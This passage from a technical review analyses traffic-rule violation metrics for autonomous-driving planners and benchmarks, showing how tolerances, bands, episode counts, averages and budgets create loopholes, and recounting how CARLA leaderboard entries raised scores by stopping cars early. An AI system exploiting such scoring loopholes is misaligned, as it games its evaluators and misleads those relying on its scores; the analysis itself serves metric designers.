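But a planner that minimises this score and gains from speed will treat 53 km/h as the limit and drive 3 km/h too fast without penalty, as drivers can when they know what margin the police allow. A tolerance set as a factor grows with the limit, so the factor of 1.1 in the Foretellix example allows 55 km/h where the limit is 50 and 143 km/h where it is 130.

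The score just past the tolerance depends on whether the metric subtracts the tolerance. If it does, as in Wongpiromsarn's metric, the score rises smoothly from zero, and a car at 80 km/h has an excess of 27 instead of 30. If the metric counts the whole excess once the car passes 53, the score per second jumps from 0 to 3.1 between 53.0 and 53.1. That jump discourages a car from crossing 53, but it also means that noise gives large scores to a car holding 53.

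An engineer could give the planner the true limit and use the tolerance only for grading, but the car will then sometimes brake for an excess that doesn't count in grading. A compromise is to penalize an excess within the tolerance at a tenth of the normal rate, which leaves about 2.4 km/h·s of noise per minute.

The threshold can change a finding as much as the measure does. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* reports many more breaches of the following-distance rule than an earlier study did, and attributes this to including the driver's reaction time in the required distance. The paper sets the reaction time at 1 second, which adds 28 metres at 100 km/h.

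### Severity bands

Under strict lexicographic comparison, a tiny difference on a higher-ranked rule outweighs any difference on a lower-ranked one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, two trajectories score 3.005 and 3.006 on the higher-ranked rule, and 100 and 2 on the lower-ranked one. The first trajectory is preferred because its score on the higher-ranked rule is 0.001 lower.

Their remedy is to sort each rule's scores into numbered bands and compare the band numbers. They argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h might be practically equivalent, whereas exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more severe. Two trajectories in the same band tie on that rule and are compared on the next one. A score of exactly zero has its own band, so even the smallest violation still counts, which it would not under a tolerance. Because the number of bands is finite, they can also combine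 all the rules into one number that an ordinary solver can minimise.

Sorting violations into bands lets a violation grow within its band without further penalty. Suppose the lane rule has band edges at 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and a car has to cross the line by 0.6 metres to get round a van. It can drift out to 1.5 metres without changing its lane score, and it will do so if that improves its score on any lower-priority rule.

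Bands can also reverse a ranking. In the case of the broken-down vehicle, one trajectory makes more progress and another breaks the lane rule less. Under exact comparison, the first ranks higher because progress has priority over lane keeping. If both progress scores fall in a band from 5 to 7, they count as equal, and the second ranks higher.

Halder and colleagues treat such reversals as errors and measure them in a simple simulated system with eight ranked rules. Each rule restricts the system's position at one time step, and the position can change by at most 1.35 per step. With five bands per rule, the solution breaks the second rule more than necessary but obeys the third, which the exact solution cannot do. The measured error is 0.9 per rule. This measure adds up the extra violations without crediting the ones avoided, so it counts the exchange only as a loss. Many people would accept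 a slightly worse violation of one rule to avoid violating another at all, and allowing such exchanges is a major reason to use bands.

Across 10,000 random scenarios, the error fell as the number of bands grew. In the example examined closely, giving more bands to the important rules worked better when the eight rules shared fewer than 40 bands, and an even split worked better with 40 or more. The driving tests use 31 bands for every rule ranked below collisions.

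Finer bands, however, bring back the original problem. Two scores that differ by 0.001 fall on opposite sides of an edge about once in a thousand cases if bands are 1 unit wide, and about once in ten if they are 0.01 wide. So the width should be larger than any difference caused by noise and smaller than any difference people care about, which may be impossible for some rules.

Thirty of the 31 bands divide the range up to a bound that the engineer sets, and the last one holds everything above it. With a bound of 30 km/h on the peak excess over the speed limit, peak speeds of 81 and 130 km/h in a 50 km/h zone count as equally bad. Unequal bands, which the method allows, would help. Edges at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 km/h need only nine bands, but excesses of 65 and 128 km/h then count as equally bad.

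It may seem simpler to skip the bands and call any two scores a tie if they are less than 0.5 apart. That can leave a planner with no best option:

| Trajectory | Higher rule | Lower rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 3 |
| Y | 3.4 | 2 |
| Z | 3.8 | 1 |

X and Y tie on the higher rule, so the lower rule decides between them, and Y wins. Z beats Y in the same way. But X and Z are 0.8 apart on the higher rule, too far to tie, so X beats Z. Bands can't produce this kind of cycle, because each score belongs to exactly one band.

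### Counting events and samples

Counting episodes rewards a car for merging two breaches into one. Suppose a car has to leave its lane for 8 seconds to pass a parked van and, 6 seconds later, for another 8 seconds to pass a second van. If it returns to its lane in between, it has two episodes and spends 16 seconds outside the lane. If it stays out, it gets a better score because it has only one episode, even though it spends 22 seconds outside the lane.

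Adding a penalty per second to the penalty per episode can fix this, but only if it is large enough. Returning avoids 6 seconds of violation but adds one episode, so the penalty per second has to exceed a sixth of the penalty per episode. For a gap of 2 seconds, it would have to exceed half.

The graded penalties in *VehicleArena* create the opposite incentive. A car loses 20 points for one 12-second episode of speeding, 15 points in total for three 4-second episodes, and none for a dozen episodes of just under a second each. The penalty is the same 20 points for any episode of 5 seconds or more, so a car that has been speeding for 5 seconds can continue for an hour without losing more points.

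The coarsest measure counts each violating vehicle once, however often it breaks the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* does this for rules about sequences of events, such as merging in turn where a lane ends. About 1% of vehicles in its German recordings broke that rule, and more than 2% in the Chinese ones. This is reasonable for describing a population of drivers who each appear briefly, but for a car on a long trip, it would not penalize any violation after the first.

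Counts of violating instants can miss breaches that fall between samples, as drive D's bursts could. If the software samples every half second and a car clips a kerb for 0.3 seconds, the software catches the breach 60% of the time and records it as half a second. The recorded time averages out to the correct 0.3 seconds, but 40% of these breaches go unpunished.

That average holds only if the timing is random, which a planner's timing isn't. When the planner compares candidates at fixed sample times, a candidate that clips the kerb only between samples scores zero for the violation, so the search favours it over one that clips the kerb at a sample. Xiao and colleagues say they don't consider whether the car obeys its rules within each time step, and they cite another method that does.

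Sampling more finely narrows the gap but takes more computing time. Halder and colleagues find that their solver's time grows in proportion to the number of steps in the plan, so halving the interval roughly doubles the solving time.

Another way is to record durations instead of samples. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) defines a "level of unsafety" as the smallest number of states that must be removed from a record for the rest to obey the rule. A second version records how long the vehicle spent in each state, and the level becomes the total time removed, so two brief violating states no longer count for more than one long one. The planner then has to work out when each state begins and ends, for instance the moment a wheel crosses the line.

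### Averages and denominators

Dividing a score by time or by the number of encounters makes drives comparable, but it also lets compliant driving dilute a violation. A car can halve its average excess by waiting at the kerb after the drive for as long as the drive took.

Under Xiao and colleagues' pedestrian metric, the total score for a violation against one person also falls as the car passes more people correctly. If that person's squared score is 0.04, the total is 0.2 when nobody else is there, 0.1 when the car passes three others correctly, and 0.02 when it passes ninety-nine others correctly.

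Xiao and colleagues compare trajectories through the same scene, so the number of pedestrians is the same for each one and dividing by it doesn't change their ranking. Dilution does affect comparisons between a quiet route and a busy one, or between two cars in different towns. It also matters when an engineer combines the pedestrian score with the score for another rule.

Every obvious repair has a drawback:

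- A root of the sum gives 0.2 however many pedestrians the car passes correctly. But a car that passes a hundred people this badly scores 2, which no longer fits the 0-to-1 scale that Xiao and colleagues use for every rule.
- The largest single score can't be diluted either, but it makes further breaches free up to that size.
- Averaging only over the pedestrians whom the car passed too closely is worse than the original. If the car passes a second person with a squared score of 0.0004, the total falls from 0.2 to 0.14, so an extra breach improves it.

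In space-left-time robustness, Halder and colleagues similarly divide the duration of a violation by the duration of the plan, so that the score doesn't depend on the time step. The score still depends on how far ahead the planner looks. With their weight of 15, each further second outside the lane adds 5 in a 3-second plan and 2.5 in a 6-second plan.

The choice of denominator can also change what researchers conclude about human drivers. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, unsafe lane changes were about a quarter of all lane changes but took up almost none of the recorded time. For example, suppose a camera records 100 cars for 20 seconds each, ten times a second, and each car changes lane once, 25 of them unsafely. If the rule applies to one sample per lane change, violations make up 25% of the samples where the rule applies but only 0.125% of all 20,000 samples.

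The researchers prefer the second figure, partly because it helps them check their own formulas. If drivers break a rule nearly every time it applies, they say, the formula is probably wrong, and measuring violations as a share of the whole recording would hide the error. But a planner can lower this figure too by adding safe manoeuvres. If one of a car's four lane changes is unsafe, its rate is 25%, and four unnecessary safe lane changes would halve it. Counting unsafe lane changes per 100 kilometres removes that incentive, but a car in heavy traffic has to change lanes more often, so it would look worse than an equally careful car on an empty road.

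## What does each measure demand of a planner or a learning system?

A planner that starts from complete candidate trajectories can score them with any measure, because it needs only a number for each one. Halder and colleagues' planner draws random variations of the vehicle's inputs, scores each resulting trajectory from start to finish, moves towards the ones that scored best, and repeats. In their solver tests it does this 20 times, with 400 variations in the first round and 250 in the last. Because the sample is finite, this method can miss the best trajectory.

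Other planners build a trajectory piece by piece, adjust one in small steps, or learn from experience. Each method works only if the measure has a suitable form.

### Search and sums

Suppose a planner searches a network of points, each representing a position, a speed and a time. With three choices at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion routes, too many to score one by one. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard shortest-path method, avoids this by comparing partial routes that reach the same point and keeping only the one with the lowest score.

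A planner can safely discard the worse of two partial routes if the rest of the journey adds the same amount to both scores. If the partial routes score 10 and 12 and the remainder adds 8, the totals are 18 and 20, so the order stays the same. The score of a route must therefore be the sum of the scores of its parts. Wongpiromsarn gives this as a condition for the existing algorithms that plan with rulebooks.

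The number of violating instants, the duration and the integrated excess (to any power) all meet the condition, as does a lexicographic comparison of several such sums. An episode count adds 1 whenever the car goes from obeying the limit to breaking it, and the current speed is usually enough to tell whether a breach is under way. With the 2 km/h tolerance in Foretellix's checker, however, a car doing 49 km/h may or may not be in an open episode, so the search also has to store whether an episode is open.

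### Discarding the better route

Duration × peak does not meet the condition. Suppose two partial routes reach the same point, and both must then spend 4 more seconds at 2 km/h over the limit.

| | Route P | Route Q |
|---|---|---|
| Violation so far | 1 s at 10 km/h over | 4 s at 3 km/h over |
| Score so far | 10 | 12 |
| Score after 4 more seconds at 2 km/h over | 5 × 10 = 50 | 8 × 3 = 24 |

The search keeps P and discards Q, even though Q would have finished with less than half of P's score. The same 4 seconds add 40 to P's score and 12 to Q's, because the formula multiplies each extra second by the route's existing peak.

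Minimizing the peak alone does not cause this problem. If one route has the lower peak now, it cannot have the higher peak after the same continuation. But the two peaks may become equal, and under lexicographic order the next rule then decides. Suppose that rule is route length, and two partial routes have (peak, length) scores of (2, 10) and (3, 5). The search keeps the first because its peak is lower. If the remaining stretch has a peak of 4 and a length of 6, the routes finish at (4, 16) and (4, 11), so the search has discarded the shorter of two routes with equal peaks.

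Severity bands can produce this error, but sums cannot, because adding the same number to two different totals never makes them equal. With band edges at 5 and 10, partial totals of 4 and 6 fall in different bands, but adding 3 points to each gives 7 and 9, which fall in the same band. A search that compares partial routes by band could therefore discard the best route.

### What the search has to remember

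The fix is to include the peak so far in each point of the search. The search then treats "at the junction, with a peak of 2 so far" and "at the junction, with a peak of 3 so far" as different points, and doesn't compare the routes that reach them until the end.

| Measure | What the search must store besides the car's present state |
|---|---|
| Violating instants, duration, integrated excess to any power | nothing |
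| Episodes | at most, whether an episode is open |
| 0 or 1 | whether the car has broken the rule yet |
| Peak | the largest excess so far |
| Duration × peak | the duration so far and the largest excess so far |
| Average over a trip of unknown length | the total so far and the time elapsed |
| Space-left-time robustness of an "always" rule | the length of the current breach and the worst score so far |

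Halder and colleagues say Dijkstra's algorithm and its relatives are unsuitable for STL robustness because these algorithms need separable costs. The last row shows a way to avoid this problem for simple rules, but rules with several nested parts would need more memory.

Memory makes the search larger. If the planner records the running peak in steps of 1 km/h from 0 to 30, each point can become 31 points. *Short and Wide Network Paths* (2019), which looks for routes that do well on both length and their narrowest link, instead keeps every partial route that no other route beats on all counts. In the example above, the search would keep both P and Q, because P has the shorter duration and Q the lower peak. However, the list at each point can grow long.

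### When the road ahead is uncertain

Chance makes the peak harder to handle, even when there is only one rule. Planning under uncertainty usually relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the expected cost from a point equal to the expected cost of the next step plus the expected cost from wherever that step leads. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) shows that this equation fails for peaks, because the best decision depends on the largest cost so far.

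For example, a car can choose between a road where it will certainly exceed the speed limit by 5 km/h and one where it has an even chance of exceeding it by 8 km/h or not at all.

| Peak so far | Expected peak, certain road | Expected peak, uncertain road | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | uncertain |
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | certain |

With a clean record the car should gamble. With a past peak of 5, the certain road adds nothing and the gamble can only make things worse. Zhang and colleagues add the running peak $\lambda$ to the state $s$, and the equation works again:

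$$J(s,\lambda) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; J\big(s',\, \max(\lambda, c)\big)$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $c$ is the cost of that step. At the destination, $J$ equals $\lambda$.

They also found that a planner may choose to circle the block forever and never arrive, because breaches below the past peak add nothing to the score. A car that has already peaked at 10 km/h over the limit, for example, can keep circling at up to 10 over. They address this by planning for a fixed number of steps, which they demonstrate in small grid worlds. Summed costs avoid the problem in their setting because every step adds to the total. But a violation metric gives legal driving a score of zero, so a summed violation score could also leave a car circling legally to avoid a breach it must commit to arrive.

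### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software improves a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) by trying actions and receiving a reward or penalty after each step. The software learns to predict the total of future rewards and penalties, so reinforcement learning also suits measures that add up over the steps.

Most such systems also discount, multiplying each penalty by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a breach ten seconds ahead counts only 37% as much as the same breach now. These systems therefore treat postponing a violation as an improvement, whichever measure the engineer chose.

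A learner can handle a peak if the software spreads the penalty over the steps. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trains robot hands, penalizes each step only by the amount it raises the running maximum. If the excess is 3, 7, 5 and then 9, the penalties are 3, 4, 0 and 2, which add up to the peak of 9. The learner needs the running maximum as an input, because otherwise the same speed would be penalized on one trip and not on another for no reason the learner could detect. If the penalties are discounted, they no longer add up to the peak. This method works for any measure that the software can update step by step, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) finds that many ways of combining rewards have such a form.

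### Limits instead of penalties

Researchers often set a limit on violations and train the policy to do as well as it can within that limit, so the guarantee depends on which quantity they limit.

The most common choice is to constrain the expected total. If the budget is 10 km/h·s of integrated excess speed per trip, a policy that obeys the limit on nine trips out of ten and accumulates 100 km/h·s on the tenth meets it exactly. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) criticizes this kind of constraint because a policy can satisfy it while individual trajectories break the rule.

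*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the budget into a limit on each action, based on how much of the budget and the trip remain. In the simplest version, a car with a budget of 60 km/h·s for a 60-second trip could drive 1 km/h over the speed limit. If it used none of the budget for the first 30 seconds, it could then drive 2 km/h over. The system therefore has to track how much of the budget it has used. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026), from another field, gives the general rule that when a budget limits a sum, the state must include the running sum.

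Zhou and colleagues limit both the expected total cost and the expected cost at each step. To train with the per-step limit, they replace it with a stricter limit on the expected peak cost. For example, if half of all trips exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h at the first step only, and the other half do so at the second step only, the expected excess is 5 km/h at each of those steps, but the expected peak is 10 km/h. Their training procedure turns both limits into penalties with adjustable weights, so the finished policy may meet them only approximately.

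A limit on the expected peak violation still permits individual trips with large violations. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that such a limit holds in every round of training, and notes that violations remain possible in deployment. A successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), instead limits an upper bound that the peak stays under with high probability.

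An engineer can also limit the chance that any breach occurs during a trip. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with an ordinary sum over the trip's $T+1$ steps. If the allowed probability is $\delta$, each unsafe step adds $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe step subtracts $\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so requiring an expected total of zero or less keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most $\delta$.

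The resulting constraint is strict when breaches last many steps. If $\delta$ is 1% and every breach lasts 50 steps, the policy may breach on only 0.02% of trips. Discounting loosens the constraint. With 101 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that breaches only at the last step could do so with a probability of about $1.7\,\delta$. The paper gives a tighter constant that restores the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

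| What the engineer limits | What can still happen when the policy meets the limit |
|---|---|
| Expected total | A few trips with very large totals |
| Expected excess at each step | A large excess on every trip, at different moments |
| Expected peak | A few trips with very high peaks |
| High-probability bound on the peak | Rare trips above the bound |
| Probability of any breach | Rare breaches of any size |
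| Excess at every step, without exception | No breach, but there may be no policy that qualifies |

*Safe Score Matching* and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the formulation in the last row. It gives the strongest guarantee, but it offers no guidance when a car cannot obey every rule, which is when violation metrics matter.

### Slopes

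Many planners and nearly all neural networks improve by following a gradient, which shows how the score would change if each part of the trajectory moved slightly. Duration has no useful gradient, because slowing from 70 to 69 km/h in a 50 km/h zone does not change the time counted as speeding. The peak violation has a gradient only at the worst moment.

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, built rule costs for this purpose. Their planner is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a trajectory in repeated steps. For an excess $z$ and a scale $\sigma$, the penalty at one moment is

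$$\varphi(z) = \left[\tfrac{1}{10}\ln\!\left(1+e^{10z/\sigma}\right)\right]^2$$

This is close to the squared excess $(z/\sigma)^2$ above the limit and close to zero below it, with a smooth transition between the two. For speed, $\sigma$ is 1 m/s.

| Speed relative to the limit | Penalty | Slope (per m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s under | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| At the limit | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1 m/s over | 1.0 | 2 |
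| 5 m/s over | 25 | 10 |

This squared penalty, like others, corrects small breaches only weakly. It also slightly penalizes a car just under the limit, as the smoothed robustness measure does.

For speed and lane keeping, Ye and colleagues average these penalties over the trajectory, which is equivalent to integrating the squared excess when plans have equal length. For collisions, they use a weighted average that gives the most critical interactions the most weight. This brings the measure closer to the peak violation while keeping a gradient for the other interactions.

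They then combine the rules into one training cost, weighting collisions at 2.5 and lane keeping and speed at 0.8 each. Before weighting, they divide each rule's cost by a scale that tracks its running average during training. As the planner learns to obey a rule, that average should fall, which makes a breach of a given size count for more. The penalty for a metre over the line, relative to a metre per second over the limit, therefore changes during training.

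Ye and colleagues also use the gradient as an explanation. They call its size the "pressure" that a rule puts on a plan, reasoning that it reflects better than the penalty how strongly the rule would change the trajectory. Computing it exactly raised the time per planning step from 251 to 465 milliseconds, and steering the trajectory by the collision gradient while driving took 571. They therefore use the rule costs only in training and train a small extra network to estimate the pressures, which adds no measurable delay.

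### Planning again every fraction of a second

Each time Halder and colleagues' planner replans, it scores only the next 3 seconds, although an examiner may later score the whole trip.

If the measure is a sum, a planner can ignore past violations because they add the same amount to every plan. With duration × peak, ignoring them can change the decision. Suppose a car has driven for 40 seconds at 2 km/h over the limit and must now choose between 1 second at 10 over and 10 seconds at 1 over. Both options score 10 on their own, but over the whole trip they score $41 \times 10 = 410$ and $50 \times 2 = 100$. If the measure is the peak alone, a planner that counts the past can commit new violations up to the old peak without raising its score. Ignoring the past removes that allowance, which is probably an improvement.

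Budgets are more dangerous because replanning can reset them. Suppose each plan may contain at most 1 second over the speed limit. The planner puts that second at the start of the plan, the car drives the first 0.2 seconds, and the planner then replans with a full budget. Every plan meets the budget, but the car speeds for the whole trip. Subtracting the time already used from the next plan's budget prevents this.

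A planner can also misjudge a violation that continues after its plan ends. A 3-second plan can include at most 3 seconds outside the lane, so manoeuvres that would take 4 and 15 seconds score the same if the car is still out at the end of the plan. An engineer can add an estimate of the violation still to come. If the measure is a sum, this estimate depends only on the situation at the end of the plan, but if it is a peak, the estimate also depends on the peak so far.

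### Several possible futures

Each measure above scores a single trajectory. When other road users may react in different ways, each plan has several possible scores, and the planner must summarise them in one number. In Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks, the engineer chooses how to summarise the scores for each rule, and the rule's threshold is then subtracted from the result.

Besides the mean and the worst case, the choices include two measures borrowed from finance, which *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) explains for robots. The value at risk is a cutoff that only a chosen share of outcomes, say the worst 1%, exceeds. It does not reflect how far those outcomes exceed it. The conditional value at risk is the average over that worst share.

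In Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example, holding speed has the lower mean collision score and gentle braking the lower worst case. The conditional value at risk moves between the two as the tail shrinks:

| Summary of the collision score | Hold 15 m/s | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 22.5 | 175 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 225 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

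The order reverses when the tail is about 0.13% of outcomes. Few engineers could say whether they care about the worst 0.2% or the worst 0.1%, and estimating how pedestrians behave in such rare cases is even harder.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of summary. If the value at risk ignores the worst 0.1% of outcomes and the threshold is zero, the car should hold its speed, because doing so has a collision probability of exactly 0.1% and breaks no other rule. When the value at risk ignores a smaller share of outcomes, the car should move a metre sideways if the lane rule allows it, and stop hard otherwise. The car should brake gently only if the collision rule allows the score of 175 for gentle braking but not the score for holding speed. Allowing a score of 175 means accepting, in the worst case, an impact at 13 m/s (48 km/h).

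A summary based on the worst trips also requires the planner to have memory. Wongpiromsarn notes that the existing rulebook algorithms need additive rules and a mean as the summary. The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its steps, but the average of the worst 1% of trips can't be split this way, because whether a trip belongs to the worst 1% depends on its whole history. Akella and colleagues define this kind of average, the conditional value at risk, through the expected amount by which the total exceeds some cutoff. For a given cutoff, a planner could compute that amount step by step, but only with the running total in its state, even for measures that otherwise need no memory.

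## What happens when driving systems are scored by these measures?

A benchmark scores a drive after it has finished, so its designers can use any measure, including those that are hard to use in a planner. Most of the benchmarks below count events or use yes-or-no tests. Teams adjust their software to raise the score, and in one well-documented case they did so by making the car stop.

### Stopping early on the CARLA leaderboard

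CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. Its leaderboard ranks software that drives long set routes, each with around 100 staged hazards such as roadworks or an ambulance approaching from behind. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score was the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor:

$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is a fixed multiplier, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.80 for running a stop sign. The formula counts episodes for each rule and combines the counts by multiplication.

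Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when this formula rewards giving up. Let $L$ be the length of the route in kilometres, $x$ the fraction the car completes and $I$ the factor by which its infractions shrink the penalty per kilometre. If infractions come at a steady rate, the expected score is about

$$100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

The first part of the score grows in proportion to the distance driven and the second shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks after $-1/\ln I$ kilometres, however long the route is. For the software tested, $I$ was about 0.43, equivalent to hitting another vehicle five times every 3 kilometres. On a 10.3-kilometre route, it would have scored highest by stopping after 1.18 kilometres.

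Stopping improves the score on a route of that length whenever $I$ is below 0.907. That corresponds to a penalty factor of 0.37 for the whole route, roughly the effect of two vehicle collisions (0.36). A driving system likely to have more than two such collisions in ten kilometres would therefore score better by stopping.

This was tested on 20 long routes. The software measured the distance driven with the speed sensor and set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres, a little past the calculated optimum because the estimates were rough. CARLA ends a route when the car has taken no action for 180 seconds. The table gives the mean of three evaluations.

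| Training data | Stops early? | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test town | no | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Without the test town | yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| With the test town | no | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| With the test town | yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Stopping multiplied the score by 3.5 in one case and 5.3 in the other, although the software drove no better. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that the score of identical software could differ by more than 1 point between leaderboard submissions. The gain from stopping is larger than this noise, but many other differences on the leaderboard are not. Filtering the training data, for example, raised the team's leaderboard score from 5.2 to 5.6. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, handled this kind of variation by training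 each model three times and testing each version three times.

Zimmerlin and colleagues' own leaderboard entry came second after completing 11.8% of the route. The winner completed 18.1% and scored 6.9 out of 100. They conclude that every good entry stopped early, either on purpose or in effect. The completion figures alone are weak evidence of intent. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that a collision can also block the car's route or make a scenario time out. But the organisers, CARLA, confirmed the practice when they announced that participants had "figured out over time" that the best approach was to end the simulation partway, and that this went against the spirit of the leaderboard.

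### The replacement formula

CARLA changed the penalty in March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the factor is now

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is a coefficient for each type of infraction, from 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian to 0.25 for running a stop sign. The coefficients keep the cost of a single infraction almost the same. The two versions differ once infractions accumulate:

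| Infraction | Factor after one, 2.0 | Factor after one, 2.1 | Factor after five, 2.0 | Factor after five, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies the completed share of the route by $I$ itself. Because $I$ is a rate per kilometre, it doesn't fall as the car drives further. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalised score for CARLA's long validation routes and the official score for shorter ones.

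Suppose a car on a 10-kilometre route hits one vehicle every kilometre. The three formulas then give these scores:

| Distance driven (km) | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 60 |

Under version 2.0 the car would score highest by stopping after 2 kilometres, while under either of the others it would score highest by finishing the route. CARLA describes its change as replacing an exponential penalty with a linear one, but the penalty is one divided by a linear sum. A car that crashes often therefore gains little by continuing. In the second half of this route, the car has five more collisions and gains only 1.4 points.

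Version 2.1 removes the incentive to stop early only if the danger is spread evenly along the route. Suppose a car has driven 9 of 10 kilometres without an infraction, and the last kilometre includes a crowded crossing. Under the formula, stopping scores 90, while finishing scores 100 without an infraction and 50 if the car hits a pedestrian. Stopping therefore has the higher expected score whenever the chance of hitting someone exceeds 20%. This incentive is much less perverse than the old one, since a car with those odds ought to stop on a real road too.

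### What CARLA's counts leave out

The penalty for a collision depends on what the car hits, not how fast it was going. Under version 2.1, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score as much as running four stop signs. A car that completes the route after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route perfectly and stops.

CARLA's list of infractions includes driving too slowly but not exceeding the speed limit. The penalty for driving too slowly depends on how far the car's speed falls below that of nearby traffic, and it is applied each time the car completes a quarter of the route. A planner optimised for this score is therefore rewarded for keeping up with traffic but not directly for respecting the limit. Speeding still lowers the score if it leads to a collision or to running a red light.

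For off-road driving, CARLA instead deducts the share of the route that the car drove off the road, so this part of the score measures distance in violation. A car gains nothing by taking a shortcut over the grass, but the deduction is the same whether the car is 5 metres from the road or has its wheels just over the edge.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* similarly argues that existing metrics generally cannot compare how severe different failures are. It proposes a score that also covers staying in the centre of the lane, weaving and following the speed limit.

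### One point per violation in the OnSite challenge

The OnSite competition tests software in a real car on a proving ground, surrounded by simulated traffic. As described earlier, its rule score starts at ten and loses one point per violation. *OVPD* shows how little that point is worth in the total. The score for a scenario is

$$S = \frac{\sqrt{E}}{10}\,(5A + 3C + R + T)$$

Here $A$ stands for safety, $C$ for comfort, $R$ for rule compliance and $T$ for the car's effect on surrounding traffic, each scored from 0 to 10. Efficiency, $E$, runs from 0 to 100, with 30 points for completing the scenario and up to 70 for speed. A car earns all 70 if it averages 25 km/h.

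A violation therefore lowers the total by at most 1 point out of 100. Suppose a car completes a 40-second scenario at an average of 17.5 km/h, for an efficiency score of 79, and gets full marks for everything else. One violation lowers its total by 1%. The formula takes the square root of efficiency, so the car can make up the loss by raising its efficiency by 2%, which means saving about 1.3 seconds. Running a red light usually saves more than that, so a car can usually raise its total by running one at an empty junction, provided it doesn't hit anything. A collision sets the safety score to zero, which removes half of the total.

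The published results don't show that any team exploited this, but the weights did affect the ranking. The winning team, T11, scored 89.44 and had a rule score of 96%, which means six violations over 15 scenarios worth ten points each. The second team, T17, scored 89.42 with no violations. T17 also did better on comfort and on its effect on surrounding traffic, and both teams had full marks for safety. T11 won because it drove faster. If the penalty for each violation had been about a tenth larger, T17 would probably have won.

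Among the weaker teams, the rule score mostly reflects crashes and other failures rather than how well they followed the rules. The lowest-ranked team passed 40% of its scenarios and had a rule score of exactly 40%. Another passed 67% and scored 66.67%. Failing a scenario appears to set its rule score to zero. On average, teams lost 13.5 points out of 100 on rules. About 11 of those points match their failed scenarios, which leaves only 2.5 for violations in the scenarios they passed.

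The competition also uses two other basic measures: a 0-or-1 score for safety and, for comfort, the share of time during which acceleration or another quantity exceeds a threshold. In one scenario, a broken-down vehicle sits in the right-turn lane, so the car being tested may have to break a rule to get past. The organisers intended this scenario to test whether software judges a necessary breach well, but a flat one-point deduction can't reflect how serious the breach is.

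### Lane keeping in NAVSIM and speed in nuPlan

NAVSIM tests planned trajectories on recorded traffic scenes, using a short simulation in steps of a tenth of a second. Its score has two kinds of terms, which *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists with their weights. Some terms, such as the one for staying in the drivable area, multiply the whole score, so failing one completely gives zero. The others go into a weighted average, so a good result on one can offset a poor result on another.

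NAVSIM's extended score puts lane keeping in the second group, with a weight of 2 out of 16. The lane-keeping measure came from *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which describes a planner that learns from rule-based scorers. *Hydra-MDP++* found that scorers based on NAVSIM's original score did not cover enough of the decisions a driver makes, which could lead to unsafe behaviour, and added scorers for traffic lights, lane keeping and a further kind of comfort. A planner trained on a benchmark's score can therefore fail to learn rules that the score leaves out.

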